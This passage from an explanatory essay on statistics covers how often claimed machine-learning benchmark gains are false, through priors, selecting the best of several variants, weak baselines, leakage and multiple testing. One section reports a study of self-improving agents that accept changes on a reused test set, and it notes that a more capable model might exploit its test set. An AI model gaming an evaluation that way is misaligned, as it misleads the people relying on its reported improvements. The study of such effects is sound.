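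$$\exp\left(-\frac{(d-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives another bell curve, with

$$\text{mean} = d\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2 s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

The probability of a false claim is the area of this curve below zero:

$$P(\text{false}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\right).$$

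Under a flat prior, the second fraction is 1. Any prior centred on zero makes it smaller, which raises the probability that the claim is false. In the running example, $d$ is 0.01 and $s$ is about 0.0125. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the fraction is 0.62. The lead then shrinks from 0.80 to 0.50 standard errors, and the probability of a false claim rises from 0.21 to 0.31. The best estimate of the true lead falls from 1 point to 0.39 points.

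The table repeats this for other priors, with methods that disagree about as often as in the running example.

| Standard deviation of true leads | 1-point lead, 500 images | 2-point lead, 500 images | 1-point lead, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 5 points | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 2 points | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.007 |
| 1 point | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 points | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

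On a test set of 500 images, a two-point lead has a 0.06 probability of being false if the prior standard deviation is five points, but more than 0.25 if it is half a point. The choice of prior matters most for papers with the smallest test sets, and hardly matters with 5,000 images.

A narrow prior seems right for a mature benchmark. Card and colleagues point out that large jumps such as BERT's are rare and most improvements follow a trend.

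### Methods that have already won once

A prior centred on zero takes no account of earlier tests of the new method. Researchers usually test their ideas on validation data, which is kept apart from both the training and the test data, and drop the ideas that fail. A method that reaches the test set has therefore often already beaten its rival on the validation data.

Suppose A also led B by one point on a separate validation set of 500 images. The two sets together work like a single set of 1,000, which lowers the standard error of the lead to 0.88 points. With the same prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point, the probability of a false claim falls from 0.31 to 0.20. If earlier tests justify a prior centred on a gain of one point, the probability is 0.10.

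A validation result is good evidence only if the validation cases resemble the test cases and the researchers have not tuned the method too heavily to the validation cases. On SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the score gaps separating submissions on the validation set and those on the test set. But that figure covers every pair of submissions, including pairs whose scores are so far apart that noise rarely changes their order. The correlation would be lower for pairs with similar scores.

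For most papers, I know of no way to choose between these priors from the results table. The favourable prior might be appropriate for a medical imaging paper with careful validation, but probably not for a paper reporting the latest of many small modifications to the same network.

### Choosing the best of five variants

The calculations so far assume that a team tests one new method. Suppose instead that it builds five variants, all exactly as accurate as the rival, scores them on the same 500 test images and reports the best. Any two of the six models overlap as much as the pair in the running example, so the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.25 points.

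All six models are equally likely to score highest. One of the variants therefore beats the rival five times in six, compared with one time in two for a single method. Each model's own share of the noise is $1.25/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.88 points, and the highest of five independent draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. So the best variant leads by

$$1.16 \times 0.88 \approx 1.0 \text{ points}$$

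on average, which is the median lead in the medical surveys.

| | One method | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Scores higher than the rival | 50% | 83% |
| Leads by at least 1 point | 21% | 51% |
| Significant in a one-sided 5% test | 5% | 17% |

In real projects, some variants are better than the baseline and others only equal it. If half of all teams have five variants that are truly one point better and the other half have five that are only equal, 38% of the reported leads of a point or more are false. With one variant per team, 30% are false. Having more variants makes less difference if they are small modifications of one another, because their scores then rise and fall together. It makes no difference if the team chooses among them on validation data and tests only the winner.

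Many researchers look at results on the evaluation data when choosing settings. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review of methods that create artificial examples of rare classes, found this in 35 of the 71 studies it examined. The share rose from 36% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. Researchers also sometimes searched more settings for their own method than for the one they compared it with. In one study, they chose from 294 configurations of their own method and 2 of the original SMOTE.

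Publishing only the wins has a similar effect on the literature as a whole. When the difference between two equally good methods' scores has a standard error of 1.25 points, the scores differ by 1.0 point on average. If researchers publish only when the new method is ahead, the published leads will average one point even if no new method is better. The mean lead in the medical classification survey was two points, which suggests many of the leads were more than noise, although papers with very small test sets could also have raised the mean.

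Other teams' unpublished failures don't change the probability that a claim is false for a given lead, standard error and prior. But readers who judge by published gains alone will overestimate how often new ideas work, and so choose too favourable a prior. Card and colleagues looked for signs of unpublished failures in 117 comparisons based on human ratings. Small studies reported slightly larger gains than big ones, as such failures would predict, but the correlation between study size and gain was only −0.07 and not significant.

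### Agents that reuse one test set

Some AI systems now improve programs by proposing a change, scoring it on a benchmark, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating the process. Test-set reuse is unusually easy to study in these systems because researchers can rerun the whole search and check every accepted change on fresh data.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a small language model try to improve a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land, proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. They tried several rules for accepting changes, with 30 runs per rule, and checked each accepted change on 50,000 cases that the search never used. They counted a change as false if it brought no improvement on those cases.

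| Rule for accepting a change | False changes, 2,000 test cases | Final gain | False changes, 10,000 test cases | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight, if it scores higher | 75 of about 390 | 7.0 points | 71 of about 426 | 7.2 points |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 4 of about 192 | 6.5 points | 3 of about 243 | 7.2 points |
| McNemar's test, corrected for 1,600 comparisons | 0 of about 39 | 2.4 points | 0 of about 195 | 6.9 points |
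| REUSE, their own rule | 0 of about 96 | 7.0 points | 0 of about 177 | 7.2 points |

Accepting any change that scored higher produced false changes 19% of the time with 2,000 test cases, and the worst rule in the study reached 20.7%. Using five times as many test cases barely lowered the rate. This is expected, because a change with no effect has about an even chance of scoring slightly higher, however large the test set is.

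Sun and colleagues distinguish three causes of false changes: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adapting later candidates to earlier results on the same cases. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests deal with the first two but not the third. REUSE deals with all three by telling the search only whether it accepted a change, never the score, and by dividing the allowed error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets an error level of

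$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about $10^{-17}$ in round 200 after three accepted changes. A candidate that disagrees with the current program on 10% of 2,000 cases would have to be about 6 points better to pass reliably, according to the formula for the smallest detectable improvement. The rule worked well here because a few large improvements accounted for most of the gain, but it would be of little use for confirming a one-point lead late in a search.

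The plain McNemar's test, which ignores test-set reuse, removed about 95% of the false changes, so most of them were probably small chance leads rather than the result of gradual adaptation to the test cases. Under the loosest rule, the reused cases overstated the final gain by only 0.4 points out of 7. Both results fit the evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle, where years of reuse did less damage than theory allows. But the experiment covers only one dataset, and a more capable model might find more ways to exploit its test set.

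### Weak baselines and other biases

Larger test sets reduce sampling noise but don't correct an unfair comparison. Suppose method A's true accuracy is 86% and method B's is 86.5% when properly tuned, but poor settings lower B's accuracy to 85% in the paper's comparison. A then scores higher on about 79% of 500-image test sets and on practically all 50,000-image test sets, where its lead is also highly significant. The larger test set therefore makes the paper more likely to report, falsely, that A is the better method.

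*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) looked for weak baselines in 885 papers on learning from graphs, such as molecules or social networks. A language model extracted 27,723 results from the papers' tables. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than an earlier paper had reported for it on the same dataset.

This share can include papers whose claims are true, since the new method may well beat the stronger score too. A paper is also counted if it has even one affected result. The papers contain about 31 results each on average, so if the problem affected 3.5% of results at random, 67% of papers would have at least one. But the rate varies widely by dataset, and reached 29.6% of results on one.

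Ritzert's definition of "significantly" is also lenient. It counts any difference as significant if neither result has a standard deviation, and it doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. The leaderboard may also sometimes combine results from incompatible experiments. The size of the gaps is harder to dismiss. In 38.5% of cases, replacing the paper's score with the best published one would have closed at least half the distance between that method and the best result known for the dataset. Some of the benchmarks may not need graph methods. In 57.3% of papers that used the Cornell dataset, every graph method scored below the best known result of a plain neural network that ignores the graph.

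The choice of score can also favour one method. The SMOTE review compared SMOTE with no resampling on 636 combinations of dataset and learning method. SMOTE won 83.5% of the comparisons by G-mean, which rewards a balance between the error rates of the two classes, but only 49.7% by the area under the curve. Resampling mostly makes a classifier predict the rare class more often, and moving its decision threshold has the same effect. A paper that reports only G-mean can therefore present a real, repeatable lead that doesn't show the classifier is any better at telling the classes apart.

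Leakage, where information about the test cases gets into training, is worse still. The review estimates that 37% of applications of SMOTE create the artificial examples before splitting the data, so some training examples are blends of test examples. It cites an earlier study of more than 20 papers that reported nearly perfect scores for predicting premature birth, and those scores fell sharply once the data were split first. Christodoulou and colleagues name leakage and overfitting as major causes of false claims in medical imaging, but their estimated probabilities of a false claim don't account for either, so a paper with severe leakage could easily have a probability near zero.

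### Testing habits in other fields

Significance tests are much more common in some fields than in medical imaging. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs.

| Field | Papers | With a significance test | Tests corrected for multiple comparisons |
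|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image classification | 126 | 13% | Not recorded |
| Medical image segmentation | 221 | 10% | Not recorded |
| Software defect prediction | 101 | 46% | 28 of 46 papers |
| SMOTE and related methods | 71 | 73% | 27 of 52 papers |

The estimates come from papers chosen in different ways. Destefanis and colleagues sampled at random from an estimated 1,585 papers, whereas the SMOTE review selected influential ones. The papers also test methods differently. A typical defect prediction study compares five methods on ten datasets with three scores, and SMOTE studies usually test whether a method is consistently better across datasets. Medical papers more often rely on one or two test sets.

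Running many significance tests also produces false claims. The median number of tests in the defect prediction papers was 24. If all the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, 24 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 71% of the time. The largest number of tests was 704, which would produce about 35 significant results on average. Yet 18 of the 46 papers with tests did not correct for multiple testing. Only 32 of the 83 papers where it was relevant gave any measure of how much their results varied, and 31 papers either did not test on unseen data or did not make clear whether they had. Destefanis and colleagues found no improvement over the five years.

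More testing hasn't made SMOTE researchers less confident in their own methods. Of 69 studies that proposed a SMOTE variant, 68 called their own the best overall. The exception was also the only study with a protocol registered in advance. In an independent comparison of 85 variants on 104 datasets, the best one beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in average area under the curve, depending on the learning method. A significance test can't correct for settings that researchers chose by looking at the same results.

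### Which assumptions matter most

We can use the running example to compare the statistical assumptions. Its probability of a false claim is 0.21 if we assume a flat prior, disagreement on 7.8% of images, one image per patient and no variation between training runs. Each row changes one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | More favourable to the claim | Less favourable to the claim |
|---|---|---|
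| Prior | True leads cluster around one point: 0.10 | They cluster within half a point of zero: 0.38 |
| Overlap between errors | Disagreement on 3% of images: 0.105 | Disagreement on 29%: 0.34 |
| Images per patient | One: 0.21 | Six, with a correlation of 0.3: 0.31 |
| Training runs | No variation: 0.21 | Standard deviation of one point: 0.30 |

The prior and the overlap affect the estimates most, and their effects can cancel out. If the medical classifiers overlap about as much as ImageNet models do, the standard errors in the survey are too large by roughly 70%. Correcting them lowers the expected share of false claims from about 28% to 22%. Adding a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point brings the share back to about 28%. Centring that prior on a one-point gain instead lowers it to about 10%. These figures are rough because the calculation uses 500 test images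 and accuracies like those of the running example for every paper.

In segmentation, the overlap probably matters more. Raising the assumed correlation between methods from 0.67 to 0.95, a reasonable value when comparing a network with a slightly modified version of itself, would lower the expected share from about 16% to 7%.

The overlap is much less of a problem for leaderboards that publish every answer. When Kotawala shifted the measured correlations by 0.10 in either direction, the number of unresolved pairs stayed between 9 and 12 of 40, and between 2 and 4 of the nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro. Accounting for people repeatedly checking the leaderboard as new results arrive raised the MMLU-Pro count from four to five, a smaller change than grouping the questions by subject made.

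The training seed matters more for some scores than for others. In a pathology study, Moutselos and Maglogiannis found that the choice of slides caused most of the uncertainty in the pooled overlap score, while the seed caused most of the uncertainty in the rate of false alarms on clean slides. Two runs that differed only in their seed had false-alarm rates of 4.15% and 2.82%. Resampling the slides made this gap look significant. They suggest not reporting any difference smaller than about twice the standard deviation between seeds, even if it passes a significance test on the slides.

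Selection and weak baselines can affect a reported gain more than everything in the table. Readers can rarely estimate their effect, because few papers report both how many variants the researchers tried on the test set and how much effort they spent tuning the baseline.
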